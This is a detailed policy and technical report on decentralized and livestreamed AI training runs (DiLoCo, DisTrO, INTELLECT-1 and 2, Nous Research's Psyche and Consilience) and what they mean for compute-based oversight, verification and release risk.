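# Publicly Livestreamed and Decentralized AI Training Runs: Governance and Safety

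## How training is spread over the internet, and what oversight assumes

Developers usually train a large AI model inside one data center, on thousands of chips that a single company owns or rents. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained language models over the internet, on machines that belong to many separate owners in different countries. Some of these projects let anyone join, and some show the progress of the run live on a public web page. Large technology companies have also begun to spread single training runs over several of their own data centers, because they cannot get enough electricity at any one site. Most plans for government oversight of advanced AI were designed around training in a single data center, which raises the question of how oversight changes when training is spread over many sites.

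Much depends on how engineers divide the work and how often the machines must talk to each other, so the mechanics come first.

### What a training run computes

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a program feeds the model text as tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), and the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. The program compares this prediction with the actual next token and calculates, for every weight, which way a small change would have reduced the error. These corrections make up the gradient. The optimizer, another program, then uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly. One pass through this cycle on one batch of text is a training step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. The operators periodically save a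 checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the gradient takes about four more. For example, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 with outside contributors in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's size as 10 billion parameters and its training data as 1 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula does not include location, so training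 the same model on the same text gives the same total at one site or thirty, which matters once a law attaches duties to the total.

### Why a home connection is too slow

No single chip could finish such a run in reasonable time, so engineers split it up. The most common method, data parallelism, gives every node (one machine, or one tightly connected group of machines) a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. After each step the nodes exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. A data center can handle this constant traffic because its links carry tens of gigabytes per second between machines and hundreds within one, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). For contributors on the public internet, the paper assumes hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between machines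 in a data center.

An ordinary household connection is slower still, with an upload speed of around 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the update time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system with 671 billion parameters. Each parameter needs a 32-bit number in the gradient, which must be both uploaded and downloaded. One update therefore takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second, or about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which means about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, the full run would last about 5,000 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also calculates that keeping each exchange under ten minutes on such a connection would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

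Besides speed, reliability is a problem. Avraham and colleagues point out that standard training software fixes its list of machines at the start. If one drops out mid-exchange, the others wait until a timer runs out, and then the whole job aborts. Failures are common even on hardware that one company owns and supervises. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, though Meta could replace the faulty part and resume from the last checkpoint. Volunteers' machines may come and go every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make almost no progress.

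### DiLoCo: work apart, then average

Several later projects build on a method from Google DeepMind whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". Its inventors, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the nodes work alone for long stretches and compare notes only occasionally. One round goes like this:

1. All nodes start with the same weights, θ.
2. Node number i takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting anyone. Its copy drifts to new weights, θᵢ.
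3. The node subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient, the net effect of H steps of local work.
4. The k nodes share their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update θ. Every node copies the result and begins the next round.

If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues tried that and got poor results. They settled on an update with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds and so moves the weights further in directions that persist. The evidence for this method is experimental. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) observe in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any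 function, so the theory behind ordinary training does not fully cover the method.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates the saving with an example. Suppose a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. If the chips exchange after every step, they compute for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. If they exchange after every 500 steps, they compute for about 33 minutes and then wait one minute, which raises the share above 97%.

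In the first experiments, copies of a model that trained separately for 500 steps could still be averaged into a working model. Douillard and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter model that had already had some ordinary training and continued training it on eight nodes that synchronized every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing. Lengthening the interval between synchronizations from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

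### Sending less, and what it costs

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each exchange still involves one number for every weight in the model. Two kinds of compression shrink it further.

Quantization means using fewer bits per number. INTELLECT-1's nodes sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which cut the data in each exchange fourfold. They also took 100 local steps between exchanges, and the two measures together give the 400-fold reduction in traffic that Jaghouar and colleagues report.

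Sparsification means sending only the largest values. The most thorough example comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained with outside contributors. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each node divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, making the message about 146 times smaller. In a technique called error feedback, each node keeps the remaining values in a buffer, slightly reduced, and adds them to its next pseudo-gradient, so that a small but persistent correction eventually grows large enough to send.

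In the original DiLoCo, the chips sit idle while all the data crosses the link at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that sends different groups of layers at different times, keeps training while the data travels, and uses 4-bit numbers. The paper puts the total bandwidth saving at about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism. In its simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips stay busy 95% of the time on a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas the ordinary method needs about 300. The actual training tests used only two copies of models of up to 4 billion parameters.

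Charles and colleagues measured the effect on quality by training models of many sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, and comparing each with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text. In general, using more copies increased the error on unseen text, but by less in larger models. With eight copies, the error was 3.9% higher than with the ordinary method at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Two copies did slightly better than the ordinary method at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters.

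The pattern is not perfectly consistent. With four copies, the penalty rose slightly, from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for those two sizes from smaller models instead of tuning them separately.

Even a percent or so of error matters, because the last bit of improvement in a language model takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI converts the figures into computing and finds that a run on eight nodes needs about 1.5 times the FLOP of a run on one node to reach the same result. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplied the requirement by 1.5 again, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much computing as a centralized one. Epoch AI rightly calls this estimate naive, since Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight copies of the model. The original DiLoCo experiments went up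 to 64 copies, and they also suggest that adding copies is inefficient. Going from 8 copies to 64 took eight times as much data and computing but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

### INTELLECT-1 in practice

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo and 8-bit compression in a real training run. It lasted 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. Thirty independent providers contributed machines in five countries on three continents. The run began with 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14 at a time. Each node was a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a leading data-center chip of the time, so the run used 112 chips at its peak. A public dashboard showed the run's performance in real time.

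Each node worked alone for about 38 minutes, the time it needed for 100 local steps, and then all the nodes synchronized. Synchronizing took a median of 103 seconds when the nodes were all in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. The chips were therefore computing 96% of the time in the best arrangement and 83% in the worst.

Nodes joined and left throughout the run. Each running node sent a signal to a central register every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. A new node had to download the current checkpoint from another node, and the whole run paused for 30 to 60 minutes during the download. Once, 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together, which disrupted training enough that the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

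INTELLECT-1 was a respectable small model. It scored 37.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, trained on the same number of tokens in a conventional cluster, scored 35.1 and 46.9. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on several other tests. Kryś and colleagues note that such projects mainly aimed to show that decentralized training was possible, and that it remains uncertain how far the gap would close with more effort.

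INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, but its nodes were in data centers, connected at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. By Epoch AI's method, a home connection of 60 megabits per second would have needed about 44 minutes for each exchange, longer than the computing between exchanges. Few households own a machine that could hold the full model and everything else needed to train it.

### Splitting the model itself

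Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory problem by giving each node only some of the model's layers, so a gaming computer can take part. Each node processes a small batch of text, passes its intermediate results to the node with the next layers, and later receives corrections back along the same chain. The nodes must therefore communicate on every small batch, and Avraham and colleagues report that each handover amounts to hundreds of megabits. Their company, Pluralis Research, compresses these messages about a hundredfold, and used the technique in 2026 to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters, mostly on consumer hardware. Epoch AI explains that as layers get wider, computation grows with the square of the width but traffic grows only in proportion to it, so larger models spend relatively less time waiting. An unusual consequence for oversight is that a contributor who holds a few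 layers does not hold a usable model.

### Distributed and decentralized

Very different groups use the same techniques. Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates mix up two arrangements, and propose separate names for them. In *distributed training*, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, which each used more than one data center. In *decentralized training*, a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. For contrast, they cite Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained in one place.

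The distinction is useful, but no training run strictly meets the second definition. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025, and the larger runs since then have not been fully decentralized either. INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralized training, had a central register of nodes and a private network that every node had to join, and its developers decided when to return to a checkpoint. In the Covenant-72B run, a program called a validator scores contributions and selects whose work counts in each round. At Pluralis, a single "Authorizer" admits every machine, and the company hosts the services that save and monitor the model.

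From here on, this report therefore uses "decentralized training" more loosely, to mean training over the internet on machines that belong to several independent owners. The amount of central coordination varies and has to be checked for each run. Runs also differ in openness. Some are *whitelisted*, open only to contributors whom the organizers have approved, and Lidin and colleagues put INTELLECT-1 in this group. Others are *permissionless*, open to anyone who meets the technical requirements.

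Neither term covers a run that someone wants to hide. A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies, train a copy of the model on each, and keep every part below the legal reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid notice. It relies on the same infrequent exchanges between copies as INTELLECT-1, but with the opposite intent, since INTELLECT-1's developers published the model, the data and the software. An open run is therefore not evidence of concealment, and methods that work for monitoring open runs may not catch hidden ones.

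### What compute governance took for granted

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips, data centers and computing that it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy, because it is physical and has four helpful properties. Large clusters are *detectable*: one with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and the biggest data centers cover several football fields and need permits and power contracts. Chips are *excludable*, since whoever holds them can refuse or cut off access. Computing is also *quantifiable*, and its *supply chain is concentrated*: TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

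A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of cluster, above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP, about 170 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the threshold as an initial filter and an imperfect proxy for risk, so crossing it does not show that a model is dangerous. It identifies the few models that deserve a closer look, first through notification and then through tests and risk assessments, whose results should determine what precautions to take. One advantage is that a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts.

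Regulators mostly take that figure on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on what developers report, with no independent technical means of checking it. The backstop is the size of the data center, since a company that didn't report a very large run would still need a very large site, which somebody would notice. Ansari calls the assumption that frontier training happens in such identifiable centers "increasingly fragile". Sastry and colleagues had noted in a footnote that decentralized training might undermine detectability if it became more viable.

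Of the four properties, dispersal weakens detectability the most. INTELLECT-1 is a poor example of this, because its 14 nodes would have been just as hard to detect in a single room. Together they drew roughly 140 kilowatts, based on the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip server. Dispersal matters for detection only when a run is so large that it would otherwise need a conspicuous site. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models.

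Anyone can estimate how much computing an open run used from its published parameter and token counts, but for a hidden run, estimating that amount may be the whole problem. The chip supply chain stays as concentrated as before, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, because low-communication methods change where the computing happens without reducing how much a model needs. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both ran on data-center chips of the kind these controls cover. However, Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone to protect privacy, and a network of gaming computers could in principle provide large-scale computing with hardware that nobody meant to regulate.

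Excludability changes less obviously, because every owner can still unplug a machine, but software that tolerates departures will continue the run without it. A regulator who wants to end the run has to find either many owners or the few people and services the run depends on.

When a single company trains a model in its own data center, that company is the answer to nearly every question an overseer could have. When training is spread over the internet, four questions need separate answers: who can see the run and how much of what matters they can see, who contributes and whether anyone checks their work, who is legally responsible for the model, and who can stop the training. For INTELLECT-1, the answers are fairly straightforward. The public could follow a dashboard, thirty approved providers supplied the machines, and Prime Intellect organized the run and could presumably have ended it.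 Later projects let strangers contribute, paid contributors through a blockchain, or divided the model so that no contributor held all of it. Each of these changes makes at least one of the four questions harder to answer.

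## Nous Research's livestreamed runs: what the public can see

Few developers have shown the public as much of their training as Nous Research, a startup known for its openly downloadable Hermes chat models. Nous usually makes these by further training a larger company's model, such as Meta's Llama. In late 2024 it began training a model of its own over the internet and showing the progress live.

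Nous's runs rely on DisTrO, its own family of optimizers for slow connections. DisTrO's nodes exchange results after every step, much more often than DiLoCo's, but send very little data each time. Each node keeps a running average of its recent gradients, breaks it down into waves of different frequencies, much as JPEG compression does with a photograph, and sends only the strongest waves.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on 32 H100 chips, once with the ordinary method and once with DisTrO. DisTrO cut the data each chip received per step from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes, a factor of 857. The DisTrO version ended with a slightly lower error but took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. The Nous team said it did not fully understand why the method worked so well, and warned that untrusted nodes might attack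 and damage a run in a network open to anyone.

### The run of December 2024

The first public test trained a 15-billion-parameter model, and VentureBeat reported on the run while it was under way. A dedicated website showed the model's benchmark scores as they changed, along with a map of the training hardware at several sites in the United States and Europe. Nous named Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data Group, Crusoe Cloud and the Andromeda Cluster as the partners that supplied the machines. The contributors were therefore professional computing providers, not volunteers with gaming computers.

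When VentureBeat's article appeared, the run was more than 75% complete and had about 57 hours left. At a steady pace, the whole run would have taken at least nine and a half days. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* later reported that training had passed 11,000 steps, that new nodes had joined partway through, and that failures of single nodes had done no harm.

### Psyche and Consilience

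In 2025 Nous launched Psyche, a network meant to host many such runs. Psyche is coordinated through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it unnoticed. Karan Malhotra of Nous told SiliconANGLE (2025) that much of the research team had at first opposed using a blockchain, and he acknowledged that the crypto business leaves "a lot of room for grift." According to the Psyche announcement, the aim is fault-tolerant and "censorship-resistant" training.

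Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains the design. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on the Solana blockchain. It keeps the list of participants and decides when the run moves from one phase to the next. The weights and training results never pass through Solana, because the nodes send them to each other directly. One cycle, which Nous calls an epoch, goes like this:

1. The coordinator waits until enough nodes have connected.
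2. The nodes download the latest checkpoint, either from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, or from one another.
3. At each step the coordinator supplies a random number that determines which data each node trains on. The nodes train and exchange their compressed results.
4. Nodes chosen at random as witnesses send the coordinator a compact record of the results that they received.
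5. After a set number of steps, for example 500, some of the nodes upload a new checkpoint. Others can leave, newcomers can join, and the cycle starts again.

Despite the language of openness, Nous whitelisted the computing providers for this first phase and planned to open the network to everyone later.

Psyche's first large run was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, mostly web text from the public collections FineWeb and FineWeb-2, plus code from The Stack V2. The run fell far short of that total. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it a "milestone for provability" and announces a shift toward smaller experiments and further training of existing models. The post gives no final token count. It probably dates from October 9, 2025, when a thread called "Psyche - Future Directions" appeared on Nous Research's forum.

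The token count comes from a competitor. Lidin and colleagues compared their own model with a published Consilience checkpoint, which they list at 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. From that, anyone can estimate the compute:

6 × (40 × 10^9 parameters) × (1.2 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. It also falls within Epoch AI's range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest decentralized runs at the end of 2025. Training on the full 20 trillion tokens would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

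The public can also estimate the pace of training from upload dates. On Hugging Face, the Psyche Foundation account lists the untrained starting weights under April 30 and the latest update of the main Consilience checkpoint under August 14. If training filled those 106 days, the network processed about 130,000 tokens per second on average. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would have taken almost five years, which may help explain why Nous stopped. The implied computing speed is about twice INTELLECT-1's average, so the network probably had no more than a couple of hundred H100-class chips.

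### A large run with a weak model

Consilience scored poorly in the comparison by Lidin and colleagues. The table shows results from three of their seven tests, the scores expected from guessing, and compute calculated with the same formula.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | PIQA (everyday physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, 40B | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 76.1 |
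| INTELLECT-1, 10B | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 77.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Guessing | – | 25 | 25 | 50 |

On MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, Consilience did no better than chance. It had clearly learned something, since it did far better than guessing on the other two tests. But INTELLECT-1 beat it on all seven with about a fifth of the compute. (Lidin and colleagues gave the models no worked examples in the prompt, which may be why INTELLECT-1 scores lower here than the 37.5 that its developers reported.)

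The low scores have several possible explanations. Nous had stopped after a small fraction of the planned training. It had also left out the usual final stage on selected high-quality data, which raises benchmark scores, because it thought that stage might make the model less creative. It planned to release a second version with that stage added. The low scores therefore don't show that training over the internet fails. This case shows that even a good estimate of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

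### What Psyche has trained since

After Consilience, Nous used Psyche to train a series of 4-billion-parameter models, each on a different mixture of public datasets, to find the best mixture. It then trained Hermes 4.3, a chat model based on Seed-OSS-36B from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes it as the company's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, usually needs much less computing than the original training, which ByteDance had already done. The run used 24 nodes in data centers and processed about 144,000 tokens per second.

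Nous also trained a second copy conventionally, in one place, and published both. Nous reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This comparison is more useful than the one for Consilience because the two copies share a base model, although they differ in the optimizer and in how the work was split among chips.

Nous does not seem to have moved most of its work to the Psyche network. The list of releases on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page, where the last release is dated February 25, 2026, includes models for programming and mathematics but describes only Hermes 4.3 as trained on Psyche.

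### What an outsider can check

The published checkpoints are the strongest evidence. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, count its parameters and test it, as Lidin and colleagues did without Nous's help. Outsiders can also check the loss curve, the graph of the model's prediction error during training, by measuring the error of successive checkpoints on public text and seeing whether it falls as the dashboard showed. The numbers will differ somewhat because the error depends on the text, but a developer who invented the curve would have to produce weights that matched it.

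Timing is also fairly easy to verify. Hugging Face dates each upload and Solana dates each transaction, and Nous controls neither record. Nous published the smart contract's address for Hermes 4.3, so anyone can look up the transactions.

The token count is less certain. It equals the number of steps times the number of tokens per step, and the coordinator publicly tracks the run's progress, but this shows only what the software counted. The weights contain no record of how much text went into them, so an outsider has to judge whether the count is consistent with the dates and the model's quality. Quality is only a rough check. Consilience had more parameters than INTELLECT-1 and more training text, yet it was worse, and the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the reason was the data, the optimizer or an error in the count.

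Even the end of the run was easy to miss. Lidin and colleagues, who work on the same problem, still described Consilience as "ongoing" in 2026, months after Nous announced its new direction.

### What viewers have to take on trust

Nous named its datasets, but nobody can identify them from the model's weights. Psyche lets each participant keep its own copy of the data or fetch it from a server, and according to the announcement, participants can also keep their data private. A viewer who sees the error fall cannot tell whether a node trained on the listed text or on something else.

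Nous explains that redoing a training step from the same checkpoint and assigned data to check it does not give an exact match. Two identical chips can produce slightly different results because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and these differences build up over billions of operations. DisTrO adds more variation because the nodes never fully average their models, so each copy differs slightly from the others.

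Nous's approach was to have several nodes do the same work and check whether their results were similar enough. One measure is how far two nodes' transmitted values overlap, another is the sum of the differences between them, and a third is the number of positions at which they disagree. An attacker could fool any one of these alone, so Nous combined them. The limits must be loose enough to accept honest nodes but strict enough to stop an attacker from pushing the model a little in the same direction at every step. Nous called a practical version of this check "still an open problem" when it launched Consilience, and whitelisting protected the run in the meantime.

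Ownership of the nodes is just as hard to see. Each node on Psyche is identified by a cryptographic key it generates itself, so one company could run many nodes under different keys. Nous presumably knew who its approved providers were, but the public can't identify them from a list of keys. The dashboard for the Pluralis run that Avraham and colleagues describe is more informative because it separates the operator's computing power from everyone else's. At one point it showed 92% for Pluralis and 8% for outside contributors. These figures reveal a lot about how decentralized the run was, but they still come from the operator.

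The hardest claim to verify is that the run on the screen produced the published weights. A developer could train a model privately in one data center, upload checkpoints on schedule and present the result as the work of a global network. For example, someone given the two versions of Hermes 4.3 without labels would probably struggle to tell which one came from Psyche. There is no sign that Nous faked anything, and faking the blockchain record as well would take considerable effort. But a regulator could not treat a livestream as proof of where a model was trained or by whom.

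### What the record leaves out

A loss curve shows how well a model predicts text on average. Neither it nor tests of general knowledge and common sense, like those in the table, show whether the model can help someone write malware or design a pathogen. To find out, people who know the subject have to run specialized tests on a version of the model that they have tried to make as capable as possible. Nous's account of Consilience covers the architecture, data and network in detail but describes no such tests or plans for them.

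The livestream also provides little information about intended use. Nous described Consilience as a foundation for reasoning models and creative applications, which covers a wide range of uses. The description is broad partly because Consilience is a base model, so its use depends on what other people do with it later.

For Hermes 4.3, Nous published results from RefusalBench, a safety-relevant test of how often a model refuses requests, including every response and its score. Nous presented the model's top score as evidence that it is "aligned to the user's values." A company worried about misuse might see the same result as a warning, but readers can at least judge the published responses for themselves.

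### Public logs without a public network

Developers can make their training records public without spreading the training across computers with many owners. BigScience, a research collaboration organized by Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022 and published its training logs during the run. A more recent example is Marin, an open-development project that used Google's AI chips to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, four times as much as Consilience.

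Marin's retrospective is much more informative than a dashboard because it explains what went wrong and how the team responded. During the first 70,000 steps, the loss repeatedly spiked and recovered. Outsiders following the training offered plenty of advice but disagreed about how serious the problem was. Some thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team tried limiting the size of updates and, on a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini, skipping suspicious ones. Neither worked for long. At 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable, and the team finally stopped them by changing the model's design in a way that other labs had already reported to be helpful.

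Two later faults were harder to spot. The model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The team found that the test questions were in the training data in a slightly different format, which made the standard version of the test unfamiliar to the model. Someone had already corrected the software that prepared the data, but the cluster was still using an older copy. The second fault was in the program that shuffled the data, which had been grouping similar texts together. This one did show up in the loss curve, as a lasting shift in the error on training text while the error on other text stayed the same. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last phase with both problems fixed.

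This is good evidence that outsiders can notice trouble early, but weaker evidence that they can diagnose it. It also bears on the claims that the public has to take on trust in Nous's runs, because even an honest list of datasets is not a reliable description of what a model was trained on. Marin's team controlled its own data, worked in the open and had every reason to get it right, and it still trained on test questions by accident.

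### Publishing a model while it trains

On Psyche, as in INTELLECT-1, every participant holds the full model while it trains. Nous went further and put the checkpoints on a public page. The Psyche Foundation's listing for the main Consilience checkpoint shows a count of about 170,000, which appears to be recent downloads, though nodes joining the run may have made some of them.

A series of checkpoints is valuable for research because outsiders can study how a model's abilities and faults develop over time, without relying on the developer's choice of tests. Most developers publish only a finished model, if they publish one at all. Nous also treats openness as a safety measure in itself. In its announcement, it calls transparent and accountable development crucial for human safety, and it wants models that no single entity controls. Kryś and colleagues accept that decentralized AI could counter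 a harmful concentration of power, but they also say it could help dangerous capabilities spread. The disagreement is largely about whether a few powerful companies or a very large number of unknown users are the greater danger.

Live release risks letting people obtain a model before anyone has tested it. A developer who keeps the weights private can test the finished model and hold it back if the results are bad. A livestreamed run releases each checkpoint during training, so if testers discover a dangerous ability at step 50,000, people who downloaded the checkpoint from step 49,500 already have a very similar model, and nobody can recall their copies.

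This risk looks small for the models Nous has trained so far. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what is already available. A model that scores at chance on MMLU adds practically none, and Hermes 4.3 started from a capable model that anyone could already download. The risk would become serious if a live run approached or passed the strongest open models available at the time.

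In that case, developers could replace the single test before release with a schedule of tests during training. Testing every 500 steps would be impractical, but they could test each time the total compute doubles, which comes to about seven rounds between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Psyche already pauses between epochs to let nodes join, so a longer pause for testing would be technically simple. Keeping the weights private until the results are in would be harder. On a whitelisted network, Nous could restrict checkpoints to providers that had agreed to wait. On the permissionless network it wants to build, strangers would train the model and have the weights before the testers did.

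## INTELLECT-2: checking work from outside machines

In 2025, while Nous still accepted only providers it had approved, Prime Intellect opened part of a training run to strangers. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried to improve its mathematics and programming. Outside machines generated practice answers, and a smaller group of trusted machines used them to train the model.

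### Learning from graded answers

Pretraining, the stage that produced INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, teaches a model to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

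1. Outside nodes download a recent copy of the weights and write 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers in all.
2. A program gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if not. For mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and for code it runs tests. A small penalty applies if the answer misses a requested length.
3. Each answer receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the average score for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those scores.
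4. The trainers adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The trainers send out the new weights.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the length penalty. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups and had the outside nodes generate more answers, which added no work for the trainers. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as training on them.

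This phase suits slow connections because each outside node sends back only its text answers and a small proof, and exchanges nothing with other contributors. In INTELLECT-1, every node had to send a number for every weight. The nodes still have to download the weights, which total 62 gigabytes. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A household with a 100-megabit connection would need about 83 minutes. The trainers finished a step roughly every 22 minutes, so that household would be almost four steps behind by the time it had the weights.

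A lag of a few steps does little harm, because a correct solution is useful even if a slightly older version of the model wrote it. INTELLECT-2's nodes normally worked two steps behind. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as quickly as they did with no lag.

However, a short test on a small model may miss slower damage. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on answers from copies of it that were four steps old and had deliberately distorted weights. The rewards looked good at first, but the model collapsed at step 184. Learning from another version's answers also pulls a model toward that version, regardless of how the answers score, and this pull can build up.

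Generating answers also takes less memory than training. According to Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to contribute.

### Who could join

The launch post invited anyone to take part without asking permission. A contributor installed a program that checked the machine's chips, memory and connection and registered it on a shared ledger. The machine then waited for an invitation from the orchestrator, a central program that handed out work. The invitation was meant to hide the orchestrator's address from attackers. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no identity check, so the generating side of the run was permissionless in the sense used here.

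Only trusted machines updated the weights, checked the answers and distributed each new version, so the people running them could have ended the run at any time. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that the central orchestrator was a potential single point of failure and planned to replace it with a system in which the nodes find one another.

Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800. The number of owners is harder to establish, as it is on Psyche. The paper's acknowledgements list 18 contributors, mostly under online nicknames, two of which appear to belong to the paper's authors. The list would be of little help to an overseer trying to identify who had worked on the model.

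### How TOPLOC checks an answer

Contributors can cheat to save money by running a smaller model, or the right model at lower numerical precision. Validators cannot catch this by generating the answer again and looking for an exact match, because different chips round numbers differently, a problem Nous also faced. Prime Intellect's solution is TOPLOC, a method that uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). For each token, the last layer of a small Llama model produces 4,096 activations, which work as a kind of fingerprint because they depend on both the weights and all the preceding text.

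1. At every 32nd token, the node takes the activations and picks out the 128 largest, along with their positions. Rounding mainly disturbs small values, so the largest ones come out nearly the same on different chips.
2. The node encodes these values as a polynomial, a formula that gives back the right value for each position. It submits the polynomial with the text.
3. A validator runs the submitted text through the correct model. Because the text already exists, the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one, which is up to 100 times faster than writing them.
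4. The validator finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the node's. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator accepts the proof if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the differences in the digits are small on average.

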